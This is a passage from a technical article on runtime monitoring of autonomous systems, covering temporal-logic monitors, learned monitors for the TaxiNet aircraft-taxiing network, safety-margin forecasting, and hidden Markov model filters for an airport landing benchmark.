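2. deletes values from the back as long as they are greater than or equal to the new one;
3. adds the new value at the back and reads the minimum from the front.

The second step deletes only values that are no longer needed, since an older value that is no smaller than the new one can never be the minimum again. With a window of three frames and distances of 7, 9, 8 and 10 m, the queue is (7), then (7, 9), then (7, 8), then (8, 10) once the 7 has left the window. Each value enters the queue once and leaves it at most once, so the average work per frame is constant, however long the window is. A single frame can still trigger many deletions, and if the distances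 rise steadily, the queue holds the entire window.

Ulus also compared how quickly Reelay and RTAMT, an established Python tool, compute margins. On three of four rule types, RTAMT took 15 to 37 microseconds per message with a bound of 10 steps and 143 to 165 with a bound of 1,000. It did not finish on the fourth. Reelay's Python version took between 2.5 and 5.2 microseconds throughout. The test signals took only two values, 1.1 and −1.1, which suits Reelay because it stores periods of constant value. The gap might be narrower with a noisy distance sensor.

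### Waiting for the future

A monitor cannot always decide a rule about the next five frames immediately. If it needs all five, the delay at 30 frames per second is $5/30 \approx 0.17$ seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s covers 3.3 m. When operators are nested, their delays add up. Checking $\Box_{[0,10]}(\varphi \to \Diamond_{[0,5]}\,\psi)$ may take 15 frames, because $\varphi$ might occur at the tenth frame and $\psi$ five frames later.

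An engineer can rewrite the four-of-five rule to refer to the past: "five frames ago there was a confident detection, and its class has failed to recur at least twice since". This version gives an immediate verdict at every frame, but the verdict is about a detection five frames ago, and the evidence is available no sooner than under the original rule.

Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL*, describe how a monitor handles open verdicts. A common software design keeps a table with one row for each step up to the horizon and one column for each subformula, so its memory grows with the product of the two. Their design gives each operator a queue whose cells contain "true", "false" or "maybe". For "always in the next one to five frames", every new frame adds a "maybe". If the condition fails, every "maybe" that is one to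 five frames old becomes "false". If it holds, only the five-frame-old cell can become "true", because its window ends at that frame.

In that design, a verdict comes out only when its cell reaches the end of the queue, so a violation that is certain after one frame is reported with the same delay as any other verdict. For an alarm, it would be better to read the queue directly and react to the first "false" that settles the whole rule.

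The computation is fast, but the monitor still has to wait for each camera frame. Hebballi and colleagues designed a circuit for formulas with up to 16 operators and bounds of up to 256 steps. It would occupy 0.55 mm² of a chip and process 1.25 billion observations per second.

The four-of-five rule needs 15 bits of storage per object. For each of the last five frames, the monitor uses two bits to store the class of any confident detection (one of three classes, or a code for "no confident detection") and one bit to store whether one mismatch has already occurred.

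### When the future has no bound

Linear temporal logic (LTL) in its basic form has no numerical time bounds, and its formulas can refer to the entire future. A monitor for such a formula is a machine with a finite number of states, but that number can be enormous. For a formula of length $n$, the general construction gives up to

$$2^{2^{O(n)}}$$

states. The first exponential comes from the obligations that may still be open. With $n$ subformulas there are up to $2^n$ sets of them. The second arises because "or" and "eventually" leave several ways to satisfy the formula, so the monitor may have to track any collection of these sets.

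The growth is unavoidable for some rules. Suppose boxes with ten-bit tags pass a gate, and at closing time a scanner reports one tag, which must belong to a box that has passed. A future-time formula for this rule can have a length proportional to the number of tag bits. But the monitor must record which of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ tags have passed, which takes 1,024 bits and gives $2^{1024}$ possible states. With 20-bit tags, it needs about a million bits. A monitor for a past-time formula with $n$ subformulas never needs more than $n$ bits, but a past-time formula for the gate rule may have to be far longer. These are worst cases, and many practical rules produce small monitors.

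For other rules, memory is not the obstacle, because no finite trace can ever settle them. Take the rule that whenever the detector loses a pedestrian, it must eventually find the pedestrian again:

$$\Box(\text{lost} \to \Diamond\,\text{found}).$$

A rule might require the detector to eventually find every pedestrian it loses. The monitor can never report a violation of this rule, because a pedestrian who has been missing for 10,000 frames may still be found in the next one. It can never report success either, because a detector that has found every lost pedestrian so far may lose the next one for good. Researchers call such a rule non-monitorable because no finite number of frames can show whether it holds.

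A monitor can either prove or refute each of the other unbounded rules, but not both. A single collision refutes "the car never collides", but no finite drive can prove it. "The detector eventually finds the pedestrian" is the opposite case, since one sighting proves it and no finite wait can refute it. A time bound makes the rule about lost pedestrians testable. If the detector must find each lost pedestrian within 15 frames, the monitor can report a failure after half a second at 30 frames per second. Somebody has to choose the bound, because the logic doesn't determine it.

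### A rule whose memory grows with every input

All the rules so far need a fixed amount of memory for a fixed number of objects. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, study one that does not. Their monitor raises an alarm when a model has given clearly different outputs for two similar inputs, however far apart in time. For inputs $x_i$ and outputs $z_i$, the rule is

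$$d_X(x_i,x_j)\le\varepsilon \ \to\ d_Z(z_i,z_j)\le\delta \quad\text{for all } i,j,$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Z$ measure distance between inputs and between outputs. The rule can apply to an image classifier that changes its answer after a tiny disturbance, or to a lending model that treats two nearly identical applicants differently.

The monitor has to store every earlier input and output. If it deleted one pair, it could miss a conflict between that pair and a later input. At each step it searches the stored inputs for any within distance $\varepsilon$ that had a distant output. Gupta and colleagues tested four ways to do this:

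- Brute force compares the new input with every stored one. The work grows with the number of stored inputs times the number of values in each.
- A k-d tree repeatedly divides the space of inputs in two, so that a search can skip regions that are too far away. The advantage fades when inputs have many dimensions.
- Sorting-based search (SNN) gives each input a single number, chosen so that inputs whose numbers differ by more than $\varepsilon$ must be more than $\varepsilon$ apart. It discards those at once and compares the rest by brute force.
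- The team's new method divides the space into cells of width $\varepsilon$ and records the occupied cells in a binary decision diagram (BDD), a compact representation of a true-or-false function. It compares individual inputs only when a neighbouring cell is occupied.

The tree and the sorted list are slow to rebuild, so the monitor leaves new inputs in a short unsorted list, searches that list by brute force, and periodically merges it into the main index.

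On a dataset of 48,800 personal records, brute force took 0.69 milliseconds per decision and used 250 MB of memory, the k-d tree took 1.21 milliseconds and used 360 MB, and the BDD method took 5.38 milliseconds and used 275 MB. Brute force was fastest in all the team's application tests, which had relatively few inputs. In a separate test with 10.5 million decisions, the BDD method was fastest when inputs had few dimensions and $\varepsilon$ was large.

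With large images of about 150,500 values each, the monitor needed between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision, too slow for live video. If each value takes four bytes, an image takes 0.6 MB, and an hour of video at 30 frames per second adds 65 GB. The team also tested a version that compares images using a summary of 384 numbers from a separate neural network. At the same frame rate, these summaries would add about 170 MB per hour. Memory would grow much more slowly but still without limit, and the monitor would depend on another network to determine which images are similar.

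An alarm from this monitor means that two outputs disagree, and a person still has to find out which one is wrong, if either is. For example, if the distance measure sums over all pixels, an image of a red traffic light can be very close to an image of the same light when green, although the correct outputs differ. The monitor also raises no alarm when a model makes the same mistake every time.

### Many rules from one learned representation

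Written rules need conditions that can be evaluated at each frame, and with cameras a neural network usually evaluates them and can be wrong. *Confidence Scores for Temporal Properties over Sequences of Predictions* addresses how to combine a detector's confidence in single frames into a confidence for a statement about the entire video. When a detector is 90% confident of a car in each of ten frames, the confidence that a car is there throughout is $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ if the errors are independent, but 90% if the detector is either right in all ten frames or wrong in all ten.

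Some conditions also lack a ready-made detector. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) defines a condition through example images. A pretrained network converts the examples and the current camera image into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar images close together. The condition is true when the current embedding is close enough to those of the examples, and ordinary temporal operators combine such conditions into rules over time. This lets an engineer write rules about situations that are easier to show in images than to define.

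Hoxha and colleagues designed their pedestrian-crossing monitor for operators, who often change their rules after training. It compresses each window of images into 128 numbers and uses these to estimate safety margins, such as the clearance in front of the robot. The rolling version estimates only the current margins and stores them as it goes. The direct version estimates the minimum and maximum of each margin over five look-back periods, which gives the 70 numbers mentioned earlier. It can then evaluate any rule that joins these numbers with "and" and "or" by taking minimums and maximums, without retraining, but it cannot handle a rule that needs a different look-back period or a "since".

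The same structure lets the monitor certify many rules at once. If no estimate is too high by more than $q$, then no minimum or maximum of those estimates is too high by more than $q$. Conformal calibration supplies a $q$ that bounds these overestimates with 90% probability. The monitor certifies a rule as satisfied only if its estimated margin is above $q$. A single $q$ can cover every rule, but the team's reported results use a smaller $q$ for each rule, which the monitor computes from stored calibration errors.

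The rolling monitor did slightly better over short periods. For front clearance over the present step and the one before it, its $q$ was 0.21 and the direct version's was 0.33. When the period reached back 16 steps, the rolling monitor's $q$ rose to 2.25 and the direct version's to only 0.56, because the rolling monitor's $q$ had to cover the worst of 17 separate errors. As a result, the direct version certified 87.4% of moments and the rolling monitor 60.0%, although the robot had kept its distance throughout.

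Hoxha and colleagues repeated the test on recorded Waymo traffic, drawn as small overhead images rather than taken from the cars' cameras. For the 16-step rule, the direct version again certified more moments than the rolling monitor, 85.5% against 74.4%. When the guarantee had to cover every moment of a run, the rolling monitor did better, with 65.5% against 40.7%.

The Waymo results also show that the guarantee for a randomly chosen moment can hold even when a monitor misses many violations. The traffic satisfied one of the safety rules 96% of the time. Of the moments that violated it, the direct version wrongly certified 31.9% as safe and the rolling monitor 10.4%. This is compatible with the 90% guarantee because the direct version's false certificates made up only about 1.3% of all moments. With the guarantee for the whole run, neither version issued a false certificate in the test,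 but the direct version certified only 52.0% of moments and the rolling monitor 46.1%.

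## An aircraft on a runway: learning a monitor from windows of simulated data

To write a rule, an engineer has to know which conditions matter. The requirement for a taxiing aircraft is simply to stay near the runway's centreline, but it is much harder to list the weather, light and runway markings in which a neural network would steer the aircraft away from that line. Engineers can instead simulate many runs and train a monitor to recognise the conditions that precede a failure.

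Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, did this for TaxiNet, an experimental network that Boeing built for a US defence research programme. TaxiNet takes images from a camera on the aircraft's right wing and estimates the cross-track error, the distance left or right of the centreline. A controller then steers to reduce that distance. The researchers had no information about the images Boeing used for training, so they treated the network as a black box. The team tested the whole system in simulation with VerifAI, an open-source toolkit for analysing systems with learned components.

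### From 500 runs to labelled windows

The team described the range of conditions in Scenic, a programming language for generating random scenes. Each run began between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., and it rained in a third of them. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline and pointed up to 30° away from it. VerifAI ran 500 scenes in the flight simulator X-Plane. The safety rule, written in temporal logic, required the aircraft to come within 2.5 m of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and then stay within that distance.

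A simulator records everything, including the aircraft's true position, but a monitor can only use signals that are available and reliable on a real aircraft, such as the weather and the time of day. Torfah and colleagues suggest leaving out the camera images and TaxiNet's own estimates, since the monitor is supposed to check these. Designers can also add signals computed from past data, such as the recent change in heading.

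The next stage is to cut each run into windows. A run of 100 steps yields 91 windows of length 10, one starting at each step from 1 to 91. Training on windows rather than whole runs keeps the monitor from relying on how a run began or on events that no longer matter.

Each window then needs a label, which depends on what happened afterwards. For a window ending at step 40, the team skipped a prediction horizon of five steps (41 to 45) and checked steps 46 to 55. If the rule held in at least eight of those ten steps, the window counted as safe. The window would be safe if the aircraft broke the rule only at steps 47 and 48, but not if it broke the rule from step 50 onwards. The horizon gives a backup controller time to take over, and the tolerance stops brief deviations from causing alarms. A deviation confined to steps 41 to 45 does not affect this window's label.

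Two identical windows can end up with different labels, because runs differ in ways that the chosen signals do not record. A cautious fix is to label all copies unsafe if any of them is. If one of 100 identical windows preceded a failure, the monitor would raise an alarm on all 100, and 99 would be false. Averaging the safety margins instead can hide a failure. If the aircraft stayed 1 m inside the limit in 99 cases and went 3 m outside it in one, the average margin is 0.96 m and the window counts as safe.

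The team used a decision tree as the monitor. It sorts windows by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is after noon, and all windows that reach the same endpoint get the same verdict. The team weighted misses more heavily than false alarms, so that the tree would miss fewer dangerous situations but raise more false alarms. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, for instance, the best verdict at an endpoint is an alarm whenever more than one in 11 of its training windows is unsafe.

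### Afternoon shadows and skid marks

Torfah and colleagues trained two monitors. The conditions monitor had a window of length 1 and used only the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting configuration. It raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather, when the aircraft's shadow confused TaxiNet and the aircraft left the runway in most runs. It raised far fewer alarms on very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow. An earlier manual analysis had found the same weakness, which is some evidence that the automatic method works.

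Even with this monitor running, the aircraft often strayed from the centreline and left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet (305 m) along it. A long stretch of black skid marks covered the white line there, and TaxiNet's estimates were wrong. The monitor could not react, because none of its signals changed noticeably when the aircraft reached the marks.

The skid-mark monitor had a window of length 10 and an extra signal for skid marks. It raised an alarm after ten steps over the marks, and a backup controller steered the aircraft back to the centre. TaxiNet resumed control once the aircraft left the marks. The backup was a simple program standing in for a human pilot, so the experiment does not show whether a real pilot would have taken over in time.

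The skid-mark monitor had both a longer window and a new signal, so its improvement may not be due to the longer window alone. Separating the two effects would take four monitors, and the team reported only two.

| | Without the skid-mark signal | With the skid-mark signal |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 1 | Conditions monitor: alarms for shadows, none for skid marks | No result; could raise an alarm at the first mark |
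| Window of 10 | No result; would hold ten nearly identical observations | Skid-mark monitor: alarm after ten steps over the marks |

A longer window without the skid-mark signal would hardly have helped, because ten copies of the same weather report contain no more information than one. Testing the signal with a window of 1, which Torfah and colleagues did not do, would have been more useful. Such a monitor could react nine steps sooner, but it could not distinguish a small patch from the start of a long stretch. According to Torfah and colleagues, small patches may cause no major error, or only one from which the aircraft soon recovers. Using history here therefore probably reduces false alarms but delays the monitor's reaction. The size of the reduction is unknown, because the team described example runs and did not report error rates.

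A monitor that used only the aircraft's current position on the runway might also have worked, because it would have been enough to predict trouble near the 1,000-foot markers, at least on that runway.

### Why sequences are expensive to learn from

Suppose an engineer describes each step very coarsely, with 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 rain levels, 8 starting positions and a yes-or-no signal for skid marks. That gives

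$$16 \times 6 \times 4 \times 8 \times 2 = 6{,}144$$

possible observations per step. For ten steps, there are $6{,}144^{10}$, or about $7.7 \times 10^{37}$, possible windows, and no set of simulations could cover them.

Most of these windows cannot occur, because the weather and the starting position do not change from step to step. If only the skid-mark signal varies within a window, there are $3{,}072$ combinations of fixed conditions and $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ skid-mark patterns, or about 3.1 million windows. That is far fewer, but 500 runs still cover at most 500 of the 3,072 combinations. Adjacent windows from one run also share nine of their ten steps, so a thousand windows from ten runs contain much less information than a thousand windows that each come from a different run.

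Exact learning methods look for the simplest machine that reproduces every label in the data. Many of the efficient ones need noise-free labels, which simulators rarely provide. Finding the smallest finite-state machine that fits a set of labelled sequences is also NP-hard, so every known algorithm is very slow in the worst case. Torfah and colleagues therefore chose an approximate method, which allows some errors on the training data but produces a monitor that is usually right.

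The number of values a monitor must learn also depends on the kind of model. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, studied monitors that use only the current conditions to choose the safest of several driving controllers, or a fail-safe. They point out that a monitor with a limited history fits the same framework if the whole window is treated as one input. Their model estimates each controller's risk from a weighted sum of the input signals, so a ten-step window would need ten times as many weights per controller, rather than a separate entry for each of $10^{37}$ windows.

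A weighted sum could reproduce the skid-mark alarm by giving each of the ten steps equal weight and setting the threshold just below the maximum. But it could not detect whether a signal changed between two steps, because no choice of weights makes the sum high for both "on, off" and "off, on" and low for both "on, on" and "off, off". The class-change check for Tempe needs this comparison, so a designer would have to add "changed since the last step" as a separate signal.

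### Training on the monitor's own mistakes

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is supposed to operate safely. For a black-box network, nobody knows exactly where that domain ends. Torfah et al. (2022) published a framework for learning a monitor that predicts from a sequence of observations when a system is about to leave this domain, and applied the framework to autonomous driving. *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) sets out the definitions and tests a variant.

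In this framework, a trace belongs to the domain only if every run that could have produced it stays safe for the next $d$ steps. A single possible failure excludes the trace, just as a single unsafe copy did under the cautious treatment of contradictory labels. A perfect monitor would raise an alarm for exactly the traces outside the domain. A practical monitor uses only the last $l$ observations and learns from its errors in a loop known as counterexample-guided refinement:

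1. simulate some runs and train a monitor on the labelled windows;
2. compare its verdicts on new runs with what happens within the prediction horizon;
3. add its false alarms and misses, the counterexamples, to the training data;
4. train it again, and repeat until it makes few enough errors on fresh runs.

The final test needs fresh runs because the counterexamples contain far more hard cases than ordinary driving. It also needs many runs to give a precise result. With 500 independent runs, a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the true share of runs with an error within about six percentage points of the measured share, at 95% confidence. Narrowing the margin to two points takes about 4,600 runs.

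Cluitmans trained decision trees to predict whether a simulated car would hit a parked one, and the car braked whenever the monitor raised an alarm. In simple scenarios, few runs ended in a collision and the alarm rate stayed stable. In more complex ones, the trees overfitted to accidental patterns in the training data and raised alarms far more often than collisions occurred.

Braking also makes false alarms hard to count. If the car brakes and doesn't collide, the run alone does not show whether it would have collided without braking. Cluitmans therefore measured how many runs had an alarm and how many had a collision. Torfah and colleagues suggest evaluating the system with and without the monitor. If the scenes are the same in both evaluations, comparing them would show what the alarms prevented.

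In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) apply the idea to Baidu's Apollo driving software in the CARLA simulator, using a neural network instead of a decision tree. The network takes a window of messages from the software's perception, prediction, planning and control modules and estimates the risk of a collision within the next few seconds. Its errors then guide a search for new scenes, which avoids types of scene it has already sampled heavily.

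The team compared training on the monitor's errors with training on evenly chosen scenes and on scenes found by searching for collisions. Training on errors raised the F1 score, which combines missed dangers and false alarms, by up to 13.2 points more than the alternatives on dangerous situations that the monitor had previously missed. A search for collisions can waste simulations on crashes that the monitor already predicts, and it is not designed to find safe scenes that trigger false alarms.

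At a false positive rate of 5%, measured per frame rather than per drive, EvoEye's monitor also detected more of the dangerous frames than the best earlier method, by 37.8 percentage points in one scenario and 29.8 in another. Its median warning times were 4.2 and 2.8 seconds, and each prediction took 2.49 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

### Forecasting the distance to a limit

All these monitors learn to separate safe windows from unsafe ones. A monitor can instead learn to forecast the safety margin. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) tried this on TinyTaxiNet, a smaller open-source version of TaxiNet, and on Dave-2, a network that steers a car from camera images.

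The aircraft had to stay within 5 m of the centreline, so the safety metric at time $t$ was

$$y_t = |\text{cross-track error}_t| - 5\ \text{m},$$

and zero or more meant a violation. The forecaster used recent values of this metric, the network's recent outputs and fixed conditions such as the time of day. It predicted a range of possible values for each of the next few seconds, and the monitor raised an alarm if the chosen forecast reached zero at any of them.

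Suppose the aircraft is 3 m from the centreline, so $y_t = -2$. The median forecast for the next three seconds might be −1.6, −1.1 and −0.7, which gives no alarm. The 99.5th percentile is a pessimistic forecast that the true value should rarely exceed. If it is −1.2, −0.4 and 0.3, a monitor that uses it raises an alarm.

Sharifi and colleagues simulated 1,996 taxi runs, lasting 200 seconds on average, and set a second limit of 5° on the aircraft's heading. For driving, they had only 175 episodes, lasting 17.5 seconds on average. The table gives the results of the best forecaster, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, for violations within three seconds. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted (100% minus the false negative rate), and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

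| Limit | Forecast | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, distance from centreline | Median | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| | 99.5th percentile | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Taxiing, heading | Median | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| | 99.5th percentile | 93.2% | 30.8% |
| Driving, distance from lane centre | Median | 62.7% | 88.0% |
| | 99.5th percentile | 98.5% | 60.5% |

The pessimistic forecast found nearly all violations, but for the heading limit about seven in ten of its alarms were false.

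The near-perfect results for the centreline are less impressive than they look, because a violation that has already started and then continues is easy to predict. In many runs, the system followed an imaginary line parallel to the centreline and more than 5 m from it. With the median forecast, the monitor missed 729 windows that contained a violation, and its recall was 98.5%. This implies about 48,600 such windows, or roughly 47 for each of the 1,038 runs that had a violation in their test data. The test data were the last fifth of each run, or about 40 seconds on average at one reading per second. In those 1,038 runs, the aircraft apparently spent nearly the whole test period outside the limit.

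A simple rule that raised an alarm whenever the aircraft was more than 5 m off would probably have done well too, but the study compared its four forecasting models only with one another. By the same calculation, there were only about five heading-violation windows per affected run. Because those violations were brief, the heading results are probably a better guide to how well the method predicts new violations.

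The team also trained the forecasters on the earlier part of each run and tested them on the later part. The results therefore show how accurate the forecasters are later in runs they have already trained on. Accuracy could be lower on a new run with unfamiliar weather or a different starting position.

This method needs the aircraft's true distance from the centreline while it is taxiing, for example from GPS, whereas the TaxiNet monitors used only conditions such as the weather and time of day. A forecaster with GPS can respond to drift from any cause. A monitor using only conditions can raise an alarm before the aircraft starts to drift, but only in conditions that caused failures in training.

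### How long should the window be?

Sharifi and colleagues varied the length of history, which they call the lookback. For a three-second forecast, they tried 3, 9 and 27 seconds. The longer lookbacks made little difference to centreline predictions. For heading, 3 seconds was too short for any of the four models to forecast accurately. The best model improved somewhat with more history, but recall sometimes fell for two of the others.

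More history cannot make the best possible monitor worse, but a model that learns from limited data may learn accidental patterns from the extra readings. Longer windows also leave fewer examples to learn from. A 17-second driving episode, at one reading per second, contains 12 windows with three seconds of history and a three-second forecast. It contains six windows if the history is nine seconds long, and none if it is 27. The driving monitor therefore used three seconds of history.

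When the team extended the forecast from 3 to 12 seconds, the best overall score for the centreline limit fell at every length of history it tried. The best model at 12 seconds was DeepAR, which predicts one step at a time and uses each prediction to make the next, so its computing time grew with the length of the forecast. It took about 10 milliseconds with 36 seconds of history and much longer with 108. The three models that predict all steps at once took about 2 milliseconds, whatever the length of the history or forecast. The team measured these times on a data-centre graphics processor, and an aircraft's onboard computer might be slower. But all of these calculations took much less time than the one-second gap between readings.

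Torfah and colleagues recommend tuning the window to the application and to how often data arrive. For TaxiNet, the window has to be long enough to distinguish a small patch of skid marks from a long stretch. A designer can also keep the window short and add a summary state, such as an estimate from a probabilistic model or a simple count. A counter of consecutive steps over skid marks, capped at ten, would reproduce the ten-step alarm with four bits of memory. Four bits would also be enough for a 15-step alarm.

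## A landing aircraft and ground traffic: estimating hidden danger from noisy sightings

A count of skid-mark steps is a good summary state as long as the skid-mark signal is reliable. If the signal is noisy, the monitor can do better by keeping a probability for each condition the system might be in. To update those probabilities, it needs a model of how the conditions change and how often the sensor is wrong.

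The airport benchmark is a test case for this approach. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) introduced it, and Skurka and colleagues later adapted it. An aircraft is about to land while a maintenance vehicle near the runway may or may not cross. The aircraft's perception system reports the vehicle's position, with frequent errors at long range and fewer close up. The monitor must estimate the risk of a collision early enough for the aircraft to abort the landing. The benchmark is an abstract model that divides the aircraft's distance and the vehicle's position into zones, whereas the TaxiNet experiments ran in a flight simulator.

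### Hidden Markov models and the forward filter

A hidden Markov model describes a system whose true state the monitor cannot see. It consists of hidden states, a starting probability for each, transition probabilities, and observation probabilities. The transition probability $P(s,s')$ is the chance that state $s'$ follows state $s$. The observation probability $O(s,o)$ is the chance that the sensor reports $o$ when the true state is $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present one.

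The forward filter keeps a belief $b_t$, which gives the probability of each hidden state after the trace so far. For each new observation, it predicts how the state may have changed, then reweights the prediction by how well each state explains the observation:

$$
\hat b_t(s') = \sum_s b_{t-1}(s)\,P(s,s'), \qquad
b_t(s') = \frac{\hat b_t(s')\,O(s',o_t)}{\sum_{s''}\hat b_t(s'')\,O(s'',o_t)}.
$$

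The belief is a summary state with one number per hidden state, and each update takes one pass over the model's transitions. If the model is correct, nothing else in the trace would improve the estimate, so the monitor can discard old observations.

Suppose that a vehicle is either crossing the runway or clear of it, and that the sensor reports "near" or "far". Before the first reading, the probability of crossing is 0.1. A "near" reading has probability 0.8 if the vehicle is crossing and 0.3 if it is clear. From one step to the next, a crossing vehicle keeps crossing with probability 0.9, and a clear one begins to cross with probability 0.05. After one "near" reading, the probability of crossing is

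$$\frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.3}=\frac{0.08}{0.35}\approx0.23.$$

For the second reading, the filter first predicts $0.229\times0.9+0.771\times0.05\approx0.244$. Another "near" raises this to

$$\frac{0.244\times0.8}{0.244\times0.8+0.756\times0.3}\approx0.46,$$

and a third raises it to 0.68. With many more "near" readings it levels off at about 0.94, because the vehicle could always have just left the runway.

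A rule that uses only one reading and always starts from the prior of 0.1 stays at 0.23. This comparison slightly overstates the filter's advantage, because by the third step a vehicle has had more time to start crossing. Without any readings, the probability of crossing at step three is 0.165, and a single-reading rule that starts from this figure gives 0.34 after a "near". It gives the same 0.34 for every trace that ends in "near", while the filter's estimate also depends on the earlier readings.

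| Three readings | Filter | Last reading only |
|---|---|---|
| Near, near, near | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Far, near, near | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Near, far, near | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Far, far, near | 0.17 | 0.34 |

The estimate also depends on the order of the readings. A single "far" reading lowers it more if it came one step ago rather than two, because the vehicle has had less time to move since then.

Suppose the monitor has to decide at step three whether the vehicle is crossing, and false alarms and missed crossings count equally. No single reading raises the probability of a crossing above one half, so the best single-input monitor never raises an alarm and is wrong 16.5% of the time. The filter raises an alarm only after three "near" readings and is wrong 13.7% of the time. The improvement is modest because the sensor is poor and the filter has only three readings.

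If two hidden states produce the same readings equally often, a filter cannot tell them apart, and *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves that no other run-time policy can either. If one of the states is unsafe, designers can still rule it out in advance or have the system take only actions that are safe in both. For a landing aircraft, going around would usually be such an action.

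The filter also assumes that all the readings are of the same vehicle. On March 22, 2026, a regional jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck that the tower had cleared to cross the runway, and both pilots died. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), which does not yet give a cause, the airport's surface surveillance system did not alert controllers. The system depends on tracking, though it is not a learned system. Seven emergency vehicles without transponders had been waiting close together, and their radar targets kept merging and separating. The system showed two targets instead of seven and could not establish tracks reliable enough to compare with the aircraft's. The red lights that warn crossing traffic did come on; they respond to the approaching aircraft and don't need a track of the truck.

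### From a belief to a risk score

The belief only covers the present, so Skurka and colleagues combine it with a risk function $r(s)$, which gives the risk of a violation within the next $h$ steps from each state $s$. Software can compute this from the model in advance. The score for a trace $\tau$ is the average risk under the belief:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_s b(s)\,r(s).$$

Suppose the aircraft will touch down in three steps and no vehicle may be crossing at that moment. The risk $r$ is 0.743 if the vehicle is crossing now and 0.129 if it is clear. After three "near" readings, the probability that it is crossing is 0.68, so the score is $0.68\times0.743+0.32\times0.129\approx0.55$. If touchdown were 20 steps away, the two risks would be 0.36 and 0.32, so even knowing the vehicle's present state exactly would hardly help predict whether it would be crossing at touchdown.

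Skurka and colleagues call the monitor with the lowest mean squared error the ideal monitor. When a hidden Markov model describes the system exactly, the ideal monitor's score is $R(\tau)$. The ideal monitor still makes mistakes about individual runs, since 45% of landings with a score of 0.55 would end without a conflict.

A cautious monitor never scores a trace lower than the ideal monitor does, and the goal is to keep its scores as close to the ideal ones as possible. A cautious monitor can still miss dangers. If the alarm threshold is 0.6 and the true risk is 0.55, a cautious monitor that scores the trace 0.56 raises no alarm, and a conflict may follow.

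### When the probabilities are only known as ranges

Engineers rarely know transition probabilities exactly. An interval hidden Markov model replaces each one with a range, so it represents a set of ordinary models. Suppose a crossing vehicle keeps crossing with probability between 0.85 and 0.95, and a clear one begins to cross with probability between 0.02 and 0.10. After three "near" readings, the probability of crossing is then between 0.60 and 0.76. The interval monitor reports the highest value, 0.76, compared with 0.68 from the exact model.

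If the true model $H^*$ belongs to the set $\mathcal H$, the reported risk cannot be too low, because a maximum over a set is at least as large as the value for any member:

$$\max_{H\in\mathcal H}R_H(\tau)\ \ge\ R_{H^*}(\tau).$$

The interval monitor is therefore cautious. The guarantee fails if a true probability lies outside its range or if the model lacks a state that matters.

With two states, the worst case is easy to find, because raising either probability makes crossing more likely. In a larger model, raising one transition probability lowers others and also changes how well the model fits the trace, so the monitor has to search for the worst combination of probabilities.

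Junges and colleagues had already solved a closely related problem, in which the system is modeled as a Markov decision process. Such a model leaves some choices open instead of giving them probabilities. For example, a driver may wait or go, and the engineer may not want to guess how often each happens. The risk of a trace is then the highest risk that any way of making these choices could produce.

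Filtering works badly for such models because the monitor has to keep every belief that some sequence of choices could lead to. It can drop beliefs that are mixtures of others, but too many may remain. Junges and colleagues constructed models with $2n+1$ states that leave $2^n$ beliefs, so 41 states can require more than a million. Dropping improbable states from a belief is unsafe. In one of their examples, a filter deletes a state whose probability is ¼, but the next observation can come only from that state, so the filter wrongly reports that the trace is impossible.

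Their alternative, called unrolling, processes the whole trace together:

1. copy the model once for each observation in the trace;
2. from each state $s$ in the last copy, lead to "violation" with probability $r(s)$ and otherwise to "safe";
3. send any path that disagrees with an observation back to the start;
4. find the choices that maximise the probability of eventually reaching "violation".

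Returning to the start has the same effect as conditioning on the trace. In the exact crossing example, suppose "violation" means that the vehicle is crossing at the third reading. Each attempt has a 5.2% chance of producing three "near" readings with the vehicle crossing at the third, and a 2.5% chance of producing them with the vehicle clear. In all other cases, the readings differ from the trace and the run starts again. The run therefore ends in "violation" with probability $5.2/(5.2+2.5)\approx0.68$, which matches the filter's result.

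The last step is to solve a linear program, which takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the length of the trace. Skurka and colleagues proved that interval models also have a polynomial-time method. They convert the probability ranges into choices, then search for the worst decisions instead of the worst probabilities.

However, an unrolled model needs more memory with every observation, whereas a forward filter's belief stays the same size. This matters less for a landing, which is short, than for a machine that runs all day.

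Junges and colleagues tested both methods on a laptop, with 50 random traces per model and a limit of one second per observation. On an airport model with 20,910 states, filtering took about 0.01 seconds per observation, because the open choices barely affected the beliefs. In a second version, the sensor could switch randomly between two modes, and filtering exceeded the time limit on every trace before the 100th observation. Unrolling with the faster of two solvers handled all 50 traces of 500 observations, even with 41,820 states, and took an average of 0.9 seconds per trace in total. The faster solver can run into numerical problems when a trace is very unlikely, but the exact solver finished only 11 of the 50 traces.

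Other methods avoid tracking a distribution over states. *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions* (2025) uses barrier functions, which are used to prove that a system is likely to stay out of an unsafe region. The method updates the resulting bounds as observations arrive.

### Learning the ranges from simulated runs

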